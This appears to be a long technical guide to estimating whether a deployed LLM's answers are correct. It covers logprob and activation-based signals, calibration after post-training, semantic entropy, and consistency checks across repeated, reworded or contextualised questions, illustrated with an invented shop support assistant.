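As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. Given enough answers with labels of right or wrong, an engineer can train a small classifier to estimate correctness from them. A common choice is logistic regression:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the answer, and the weights w and the constant b come from training.

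Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained such classifiers on 11 open models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The classifiers reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. On the four models where they compared methods, P(True), token entropy and a measure based on repeated answers reached only 0.44 to 0.64. A model often gives a popular misconception a high probability, so the answer will appear safe on any signal that depends on that probability.

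The advantage disappeared on three more ordinary question sets. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on them, and a simple classifier based on activations reached 0.91 to 0.97.

Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA alone also transferred badly, with an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other datasets. A classifier that the shop trained on questions about returns might be close to guessing on questions about warranties. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. Cho and colleagues tested the classifiers on right and wrong answers that they supplied, not on text that the models wrote freely, which is what a monitor would have to score.

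This method requires access to the model's internals, so in practice the operator has to run an open model. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for closed models, in which a separate model estimates whether a response is correct without seeing the original model's probabilities or activations. Trained on responses from seven LLMs, the separate model reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven.

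| Signal | Access required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or lowest token probability | Logprobs of the answer's tokens | Storage |
| Entropy | Logprobs of the top 20 tokens at each step | More storage |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens per answer |
| P(True) | Logprobs | A second call per answer |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internals | Labelled answers, and retraining for each new model |
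| Separate estimator such as Pinocchio | Text only | One pass through another model |

### What providers withhold

Many operators cannot use most of the methods in this table. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn logprobs from its reasoning models, Anthropic has never offered them, and Google has disabled them on Gemini 3.x without announcing it. No provider of a frontier model exposes activations. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares only methods that ask the model about its uncertainty, because the others either need access that most commercial services don't give or cost too much over many steps.

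Documentation is an unreliable guide to whether a model returns logprobs. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists Google's API among those documented to support up to 20 logprobs per token. A month later, the other paper reported that Google had disabled them on its newer models. *Echoes within the Reasoning* also warns that some reasoning models may restrict logprobs even when the provider's API supports them. Operators can check by sending one request to the exact model they use, and should repeat the check whenever they change models.

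### Hidden reasoning and post-training

Even where logprobs are available, reasoning can make them less informative. Suppose the invented assistant finds one help page that says the period is 30 days and another that says 14, and picks the second in a hidden chain of reasoning before it writes the answer. "14" may then have a probability of 0.99 in the answer because the assistant has already chosen it, and the operator cannot see the earlier token where the assistant was uncertain.

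*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning tended to make the probability of the answer a worse signal of uncertainty, even when it improved average accuracy. After reasoning, the probability measured whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, which is much easier to achieve than agreement with the image. Mallappa's result with visible reasoning shows that seeing the whole chain doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

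Post-training is another cause of misleading confidence. Providers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The first stage rewards accurate probabilities. If a base model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its training score. Training on ratings has no such built-in correction.

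Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but many post-trained models were overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. The version trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly worse calibrated than the base model or a version trained only on example answers. They estimated confidence from 50 answers to each question, so their results apply only indirectly to the logprobs of a single response.

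Providers publish little that would help an operator correct for this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Estimating a slice instead of judging an answer

A signal with these weaknesses may be too poor for deciding whether to show a customer a particular answer. It can still help estimate how accurate the application is on a slice of its traffic, which is a subset with a shared feature such as topic, language or software version.

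Memoli Buffa and Del Corro designed Entropy Sentinel for this purpose. For each response, the software computes the entropy at every token from the top 20 logprobs, then summarises the response in 17 numbers. Eleven describe the entropy: its mean, maximum, standard deviation and sum, five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, and two measures of the distribution's shape. The other six come from the probabilities of the chosen tokens and overlap heavily. For example, the mean logprob, the geometric mean of the probabilities and perplexity rank responses identically.

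No single number worked everywhere. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mean logprob had an AUROC of 0.72 for the model Phi-3.5-mini but 0.33 for GPT-OSS-20B, which means that GPT-OSS was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Entropy Sentinel therefore trains a classifier on labelled responses to turn the numbers into an estimated probability of being right, P̂(x). It averages these estimates over the n responses in a slice:

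estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_x P̂(x)

The researchers tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. They chose two training set-ups in advance. In the better one, the classifier learned from one easy benchmark, GSM8K, and one hard one, OlympiadBench, then estimated accuracy on the other eight. For this test it used only ten of the entropy statistics. The average error ranged from 0.03 for Phi-3.5-mini to 0.15 for GPT-OSS-20B. When the classifier trained on two benchmarks of medium difficulty instead, the range was 0.09 to 0.19.

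The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of classifier. Across all the combinations tested, the median error was 0.20 to 0.27 with one training benchmark and 0.06 to 0.16 with four. A much simpler method sets a cut-off on the maximum entropy of a response and counts how many responses fall on the confident side. It did at least as well overall, with a median error of 0.08 against 0.13 for the classifier. But it works only with right-or-wrong labels, whereas the classifier can also learn from graded scores.

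The error in the estimate for a slice was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Differences in AUROC explained less than 10% of the variation in error, and under 1% in the better set-up. Some estimates were accurate even where the AUROC was close to 0.5.

This is possible because random errors cancel in an average. Suppose each estimate is the true probability that the answer is right, plus a bias b shared by all answers in the slice and a random error with standard deviation σ. If the random errors are independent, the average over n answers is off by b plus a random error of about σ/√n. With σ at 0.2, a single score cannot reliably distinguish an answer that is 96% likely to be right from one that is 80% likely. Over 400 answers, the random error shrinks to 0.01, so the shop could easily tell a topic with 96% accuracy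 from one with 80%.

Choosing individual answers for review is harder. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and a person at the shop reads the 50 most suspicious of the day's 20,000 answers. With an AUROC of 0.6, about five of the 50 would be wrong, compared with two in a random sample. With an AUROC of 0.8, about half would be wrong. So a score that hardly helps the reviewer may still be good enough to chart accuracy by topic.

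However, Entropy Sentinel may not be precise enough to detect the shop's main worry. If wrong answers doubled from 4% to 8%, accuracy would fall by 0.04, and only one of the nine models had an average estimation error smaller than that. If some of this error is constant for a given topic, comparing that topic's estimates from week to week would cancel that part. But Entropy Sentinel compared different benchmarks and did not test changes over time.

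Entropy Sentinel was also tested on WildBench, a set of real chat requests in 11 categories, where there is usually no single right answer. A model judge, GPT-5.4-Mini, scored each response, and the classifier had to predict how the categories' scores would compare. For four of the nine models, the predictions had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the judge's scores. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and could have been due to chance. Response length did not explain the good results. For Phi-3.5-mini, its correlation with the judge's scores was 0.13, against 0.91 for Entropy Sentinel. But each correlation rests on only 11 categories, and nobody has explained why the method works for some models and fails for others. A good result on the mathematics benchmarks did not predict a good result on chat, so an operator would have to test the method on the application's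 own model and traffic.

### When the whole slice shares the same bias

Averaging does not reduce b. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were correct. Another thousand answers would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap of 16 percentage points.

The shop may not be able to measure the bias once and subtract the same amount from every slice, because Wang and colleagues show that the bias can vary with difficulty. They trained a model to state calibrated confidence and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so a chart of average confidence would have greatly understated the drop in accuracy.

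A change in settings can also shift the scores of a whole slice. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that a new temperature, prompt or answer format can change the entropy without changing the quality of the answers, and they recommend retraining the classifier after any such change. If the shop told its assistant to reply in a fixed template, the average entropy would probably fall, and the chart would show an improvement even if the answers were no better.

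The out-of-date help page from the first section has the same effect on a smaller scale. The assistant copies the old delivery charge from the page and assigns each copied digit a probability close to 1. Its answers about delivery charges are all wrong, but their average confidence may be the highest of any topic. The shop can find the bias only by checking some of those answers against the charge that customers pay.

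## Agreement among repeated answers to the same question

An operator can also get evidence by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answer changes. A detail that the model took from a help page will usually reappear, while a fabricated one tends to change because nothing made the model more likely to produce it than the alternatives. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such fabrications confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical.

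This reasoning holds only if consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) tested three mathematical versions of this idea on eight datasets and found support for it in question answering, summarisation and database query writing.

The simplest measure is self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If an assistant answers a question about returns ten times and six of the answers are "30", self-consistency is 0.6. This works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but for whole sentences the software needs a way to decide which answers match. Comparing words is not enough, because replies often differ only in wording.

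### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is entropy calculated over groups of answers that mean the same thing. To calculate it, the software samples several answers to one question, typically ten at a temperature of 1.

The software then groups the answers by two-way entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "You can return shoes within 30 days for a full refund" entails "You can return shoes within 30 days", but not the other way round, so a strict comparison puts them in different groups. The software includes the question with each answer when comparing them, because "30 days" isn't a claim by itself. The first answer starts a group. Each later answer joins an existing group if it and that group's first member entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. A small model trained to recognise entailment or a general-purpose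 LLM can make the comparisons.

Finally, the software computes the entropy. If n_k of the N answers are in group k, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_k (n_k / N) ln(n_k / N)

Suppose six of the assistant's ten answers mean 30 days, three mean 14 and one means 60. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers mean 30 days, the entropy is 0, even if their wording differs. If all ten mean different things, the entropy is at its maximum, 2.30.

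This version uses only counts. Another version adjusts the probability of each answer for length, adds up the probabilities in each group, and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly, so an operator can use the method even if the provider doesn't return logprobs.

Semantic entropy distinguishes some cases that self-consistency does not. If ten answers fall into two groups by meaning, one of six and one of four, self-consistency is 0.6 and entropy is 0.67. If six answers agree and the other four each mean something different, self-consistency is still 0.6, but entropy is 1.23. However, entropy measures only how much the repeated answers vary, not whether they agree with the reply the customer received. If the assistant told her 14 days and ten repeated answers all mean 30, entropy is zero even though none of them matches her reply.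 The shop should therefore also record how many of the repeated answers agree with the one it sent. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) makes the same distinction and describes comparison with the actual reply as better suited to judging a specific answer.

### The 2024 results

The idea first appeared in a 2023 conference paper by three of the four researchers. For the 2024 version, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and school mathematics, using 400 test questions from each dataset. Each model answered each question once at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked that answer right or wrong against a reference. The researchers computed the entropy from ten more answers generated at a temperature of 1.

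Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored shared meanings, 0.698 for a version of P(True) that also showed the model its sampled answers, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on activations. Semantic entropy's AUROC hardly varied between model families or sizes.

In these tests, the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The shop's assistant does receive such passages. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding them to trivia questions raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. A cut-off that suits a model answering from memory would therefore flag too few answers in an application that retrieves documents.

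Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training.

### Errors in the grouping step

The score's accuracy depends on how well the software judges whether two answers mean the same thing. In one of the 2024 examples, a model was asked when a television service launched. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and one gave only the year. The software put them in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the paper, describes the opposite mistake. The software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, even though the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames.

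*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measured both kinds of error on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Another method, which needs less computation, compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. It gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact. In the shop, scoring matching answers too low would cause false alarms, and scoring contradictory answers too high would hide wrong delivery charges.

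Hoche and colleagues then trained a model to compare answers. In its training examples, they labelled two correct answers to the same question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Substituting this model into existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best existing method. It also needs less computation, because it processes each answer once instead of processing each pair.

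An operator may not need any of these models if the application's answers contain a few standard facts. The shop, for example, could extract the number of days or the delivery charge from each reply and compare the numbers directly.

### Newer models

The 2024 figures don't hold for current models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, and was close to guessing on four of the seven. Across the models in the study, the sampled answers often formed a single group even when the response was wrong. This happened for 39% of wrong responses on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

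The grouping method probably accounts for part of this. Pawar and colleagues compared answers using embeddings, and counted them as equivalent if their similarity was above a threshold, set between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the dataset. The financial texts contained similar names and nearby figures, which embeddings separate poorly. A variant called von Neumann entropy uses the same similarities but doesn't force answers into groups. With GPT-5.4 it scored 0.750 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy, so the sampled answers must have differed in ways that the grouping discarded. But the variant isn't dependable, since it scored only 0.468 on the same dataset with GPT-4.1-mini.

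Training can also make a model give the same answer each time. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. The figures for the instruction-tuned versions of two other models were 5.5% and 1.0%, so an operator has to measure the effect on the model in use. When Liu followed one model through its training, the largest increase came with Direct Preference Optimization, which Nakkiran and colleagues found harmful to calibration.

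If all ten answers fall into one group, the semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so its AUROC on such questions is exactly 0.5. Token probabilities can still carry some information on these questions, where Liu obtained an AUROC of 0.603 from token entropy. Pawar and colleagues combined the token probabilities of all ten answers with their semantic entropy in a classifier, and its best version came within 0.05 of the highest AUROC in 20 of 26 comparisons. However, the classifier needs labelled answers from the application's own domain, and the small datasets leave the ranking of the methods uncertain.

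### Reasoning models

Repeating a question is especially expensive with a reasoning model, because every sample includes another long chain of reasoning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tests how much operators gain from the extra samples, using three open models and 17 sets of questions. Most of the questions were multiple choice, which made the answers easy to group. The paper compares self-consistency, stated confidence (averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer), and a plain average of the two.

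| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Self-consistency, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both signals, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining self-consistency and stated confidence over two samples did better than using either signal alone over eight. With two samples, self-consistency can take only two values, so many answers tie, and stated confidence helps to rank the tied answers. The exact weighting made little difference. Stated confidence generally did better than self-consistency, but not in law, which Del and colleagues count among the humanities. There, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.574, while eight samples of self-consistency reached 0.668.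 Questions about a shop's terms and conditions may resemble law more than mathematics, so the shop would have to test both signals.

### Long answers

A reply with several paragraphs can be right about the return period and wrong about the delivery charge, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early method for this problem, sampled 20 more passages for each original and checked whether they supported each of its sentences. It needed neither token probabilities nor an outside database. The researchers tested it on 238 GPT-3 passages containing 1,908 labelled sentences, and acknowledged that it required heavy computation.

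Farquhar and colleagues checked long text by turning its claims into questions. In their test on biographies by GPT-4, an LLM split each biography into factual claims. For each claim, it then wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the software computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, but the test had only 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method also requires many extra calls. With about seven claims per biography, checking a single paragraph takes some 130 extra answers, not counting the calls that write the questions.

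*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) needs less computation because it uses the same 25 resampled responses for every claim. An entailment model classifies each response as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the entropy over these three outcomes, so it is zero both when all 25 responses support the claim and when all 25 contradict it. Anyone using the method should therefore also record the share of responses that support the claim.

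Claims in a long answer can also depend on one another. If the assistant wrongly assumes that an order came from abroad, its next three statements about customs may be wrong for the same reason. *IUQ* (2026) therefore carries one claim's inconsistency forward to later claims, with a weight that decreases along the text, and finds that this works better than other ways of passing errors on.

### The cost for the invented assistant

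Ten extra samples for every answer would add 200,000 calls a day to the shop's normal 20,000. OATML estimates the total computation at roughly ten times that of simply answering. If the shop checks only 5% of its answers, it needs 10,000 extra calls a day, half its normal load. Grouping each set of ten answers by the method above also takes 18 one-way entailment checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. For 1,000 questions a day, that adds 18,000 to 90,000 checks, although a small model can do them.

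The shop can take fewer samples, but it will then miss more inconsistencies. Suppose the assistant gives the right period 90% of the time and the same wrong one 10% of the time. Ten samples will all agree in 35% of cases, five samples in 59% and two samples in 82%. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead samples each question only until the estimate of its entropy is precise enough. Another problem is that ordinary sampling returns many exact duplicates when answers are short. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* proposes beam search, which produces distinct answers by following several of the most probable continuations at once. To use it, the operator needs control over how the model generates text.

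The shop then has to choose which 1,000 answers to check. A random sample will contain about 40 of the day's 800 wrong answers. It represents all traffic, so the shop can use it to track how inconsistency changes from week to week or differs between topics.

Alternatively, the shop can check the answers marked most suspicious by a signal that takes little compute, such as token entropy. If that signal has an AUROC of 0.7 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width, the 1,000 most suspicious answers will include about 136 wrong ones. Reviewers will find more errors this way, but the sample no longer represents the traffic, and it leaves out errors that the model made with high token probabilities. The shop could split its reviews equally between the two methods, using the random sample for charts and the suspicious answers to find individual errors.

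Checking before the reply goes out can stop a wrong answer, but it makes the customer wait. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay is closer to that of one extra answer than ten, though a customer in a chat will still notice it. If the shop checks after replying, it avoids the delay and can use cheaper off-peak processing where the provider offers it. However, the customer will already have read the wrong return period, and the shop can only send a correction. That may be acceptable for most questions, but the shop might prefer to check before confirming something costly, such as a refund on a large order.

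A check that repeats a question later has to use the prompt and documents saved in the trace. If the shop corrects its help page at noon and repeats the morning's questions in the evening with a fresh search, the correction will make the new answers disagree with the old ones, regardless of how uncertain the model was.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Operators who run an open model can avoid most of the sampling. Kossen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict from the model's activations whether the semantic entropy of a question would be high or low. Training requires ten samples per question but not the correct answers, so the shop could train on its own unlabelled traffic. After training, a single generation is enough. The prediction also worked from the activations at the last token of the question, so an application could decline a question or pass it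 to a person before generating an answer.

These classifiers transferred to unfamiliar datasets better than classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers. For three models giving short answers, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher. They did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small model to predict the whole distribution of meanings among possible answers to a question, instead of one high-or-low label. The small model can therefore estimate both how varied the answers would be and how probable a particular answer is. Liu reports that, on four of seven models, it outperformed the sampled measure it had learned from.

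### Questions and settings that distort the score

Some questions have many right answers. If a customer of the invented shop asks what to buy a friend who has taken up running, ten samples might suggest ten different products, all of them good, and the entropy would still be 2.30. The shop should leave such questions out of the check, or compare them only with questions of the same kind.

Ambiguous questions also raise the entropy. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If a customer asks "How long do I have?", the assistant may sometimes answer about returns and sometimes about the warranty. The shop shouldn't count this disagreement as a factual error, but it is useful because it suggests the assistant should have asked what she meant.

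Refusals can make measured uncertainty misleadingly low. Ten replies that the information is unavailable agree perfectly and have an entropy of zero. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown".

Agreement means little at a low temperature, because the setting itself makes answers more alike. In the example with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 without any change to the model. In Liu's main test, all the answers had the same meaning for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1 and 38% at 1.5. An assistant that normally runs near zero therefore needs a higher temperature when generating the repeated answers. No single value is always best. The combined classifier of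 Pawar and colleagues worked best at 0.5 on ambiguous questions and at 1.2 on questions that require several facts.

Cached responses also produce false agreement. Some applications and gateways store complete replies and return the stored copy when an identical request arrives, so the ten "samples" are one answer copied ten times. (The prompt caches described earlier don't cause this, because the model still writes a new reply.) The shop should turn off response caching for these requests, and it can test the setup by asking ten times for a random eight-digit number. If all ten replies are identical, they probably came from a cache, or the temperature setting had no effect.

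## Consistency of answers across similar questions

Asking a model exactly the same question several times shows whether its answer varies, but customers rarely use identical wording. The invented assistant told one customer that she had 30 days to return shoes and another that she had 14. It might give the same answer to each customer's wording ten times out of ten, in which case the semantic entropy would be zero for both wordings even though the two answers conflict.

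Active checks look for conflicting answers by rewording a real question, or adding context to it, and sending the new version to the application. Passive checks compare the answers to similar questions that customers have already asked.

### Rewording the question

Paraphrase consistency is the share of reworded versions of one question that receive the most common answer. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define it for k rewordings as

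PC@k = max_a (number of rewordings that receive answer a) / k

They generate every answer at temperature zero, so that differences come from the wording and not from the random draw.

Suppose the assistant has told a customer "14 days" and the monitor sends it five rewordings of her question. Four receive "30 days" and one receives "14 days", so the paraphrase consistency is 0.8. That looks fairly high, even though the customer received the less common answer. The mismatch rate measures how often this happens, as the share of questions whose original wording receives a different answer from the most common one across all wordings. Here four of the six answers are "30 days", so the question counts as a mismatch.

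A third measure is the share of question sets that receive at least two different answers. This share tends to rise with the number of rewordings per set, because each rewording is another chance for the answers to differ. Two figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of rewordings per set.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 13 models, using two datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. It compared grades, such as correct, incorrect or not attempted, rather than answers. Changing the wording mostly moved average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions received a different grade in their original wording than in most wordings, and up to 47% of sets of wordings contained conflicting grades.

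Average accuracy hides this inconsistency because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If rewording 100 questions makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of the small model Qwen-3 1.7B did not change, but its mismatch rate was 23%.

The highest figures come from small models. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, had conflicting grades in 8% of sets on competition mathematics, 15% on school mathematics, 21% on TruthfulQA and 30% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for most models. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning helped, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the problem. Some disagreement also doesn't show up in the grades, since two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. A monitor on live traffic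 has no grades, so it has to compare the answers directly.

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5, with rewordings written by small models trained to keep a question's meaning while making other models fail. Among questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single rewording led to a wrong answer in 4.5% to 9.9% of cases, and at least one of five did so in 12% to 26%. Customers don't look for the wording most likely to confuse the assistant, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary use.

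Some of the disagreement in such tests may not come from the wording, because output can vary even at temperature zero. The shop can measure this by sending the original question five more times alongside the five rewordings. If the repeated originals disagree as often as the rewordings do, the wording isn't the cause.

Models often answer at least one version of a question correctly, but having them reword a question before answering can also lead to more wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues tested this by having models write several rewordings of factual questions before answering. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but all six also gave more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. With Qwen3 8B, right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%. For a support assistant, the harm from the extra wrong answers would outweigh the benefit of the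 extra right ones.

### Adding neutral context

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) leave the question unchanged and put a sentence before it, which must be on the same topic but not affect the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they say that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. For the invented shop, the sentence might be "Many people buy shoes online in autumn." If the assistant then changes its answer on the return period from 30 days to 14, its first answer probably had weak support.

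The method takes 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added context. A small language model decides which answers are equivalent, and the software computes a distance D between the two sets, scaled from 0 to 1. Cross-contextual consistency is then

C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original, answers with added context)

Wu and colleagues compared C3 with three other signals on six benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC on three of the benchmarks, averaged over 16 models.

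| Signal | School arithmetic (SVAMP) | Short facts (SimpleQA) | High-school statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-contextual consistency | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.597 |
| Self-consistency | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.577 |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.547 |
| Stated confidence | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.496 |

C3 had the highest AUROC on all six benchmarks, but its lead over self-consistency, which repeats the same question, was often small. Paraphrase consistency, which rewords the question, did worse than self-consistency on all six. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to rewordings that change the meaning.

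The table also shows that errors on hard questions are not necessarily hard to detect. Most models fail on SimpleQA, but their wrong answers tend to change, so the signals work fairly well. On high-school statistics, even the best signal is not much better than guessing. The researchers found that the models gave stable wrong answers to a cluster of statistics questions, with or without the added context.

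C3 depends on the distance between the distributions of answers in two conditions, so it doesn't detect inconsistency that is the same in both. If the assistant said "30" 60% of the time and "14" 40% of the time in both conditions, the distance would be zero and the C3 score would be perfect, even though many customers would read a wrong number. An operator who uses C3 should therefore also record the agreement within each set of answers.

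At 60 answers per question, checking 1,000 questions a day this way would also take 60,000 calls, three times the shop's normal traffic. Wu and colleagues report that a small model can write the added sentences almost as well as a large one, but the application's own model still has to produce all the answers.

### Rewordings that change the question

A rewording that looks harmless can change a question's meaning. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a question about a person's nationality that a model reworded as a question about ethnic background. "American" answers the original but perhaps not the new version. A monitor that compared the answers to the two questions could report a conflict even though both were right.

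The paper measured the effect of rewriting questions on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that often require combining several documents. With the original wording, 37.0% of answers matched the reference answer exactly. This fell to 36.4% when the rewriting model could see the right answer and had to keep it valid, and to 27.4% when it could not see the answer. Most of the larger drop probably comes from rewrites that changed the meaning of the questions, since the application's model was the same throughout.

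A monitor on live traffic doesn't have the correct answer to give the rewriting model, so this resembles the 27.4% case. The shop can instead tell the model what kind of answer to expect, such as a number of days counted from delivery, which should prevent some changes in meaning.

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions, then filtered the results. They kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original, because a near-copy tests very little. A model judge then checked that both versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a separate entailment model had to give a score of at least 0.75 for entailment in each direction. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs judged the two questions to be the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

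Rewording a question in varied ways without changing its meaning is difficult. Yu and colleagues compared several rewriting models on TruthfulQA, and a judge found that the models preserved the meaning in 65% to 99% of cases. The two highest-scoring models mostly produced near-copies. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, preserved the meaning in 96% of cases with considerably more variety.

Even if 96% of rewordings keep the question's meaning, a set of five has an 18% chance of containing at least one that changes it, assuming the errors are independent. Of 1,000 questions that the shop checks in a day, about 185 would have such a rewording, while only about 40 would have received a wrong answer. Not every change of meaning changes the answer, but false alarms could still easily outnumber real errors.

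Short questions are especially risky to reword. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), a test of consistency across rewordings, left out all questions of fewer than ten words because small changes can easily alter their meaning. Support customers often write questions this short, such as "How long do I have?" The shop would need to add context from the rest of the conversation before rewording such a question.

In an application that retrieves documents, rewording a question also changes what the model reads. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measured the overlap between the search results for two rewordings. This is the number of documents in both results divided by the number in either. If two searches return five documents each and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. The average overlap on six question sets was only 27% to 52%.

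These differences accounted for part of the inconsistency. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a model judge found 62.5% of answer pairs consistent when each rewording had its own search, and 71.9% when all rewordings used the same documents. The shop can diagnose a conflict the same way, by having the monitor rerun the rewordings with the documents saved in the original trace. If the conflict disappears, an engineer should look at the search first.

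### Comparing questions that customers really asked

Passive checks compare answers the assistant has already given to customers, so they need no rewriting model and no extra answers. They can't check a question that only one customer asks, but the traffic contains many answers to popular questions. Suppose again that the assistant gives the right return period 90% of the time and the same wrong one 10% of the time. Two customers who ask will get conflicting answers 18% of the time. With 20 customers, the chance of at least one conflict rises to 88%.

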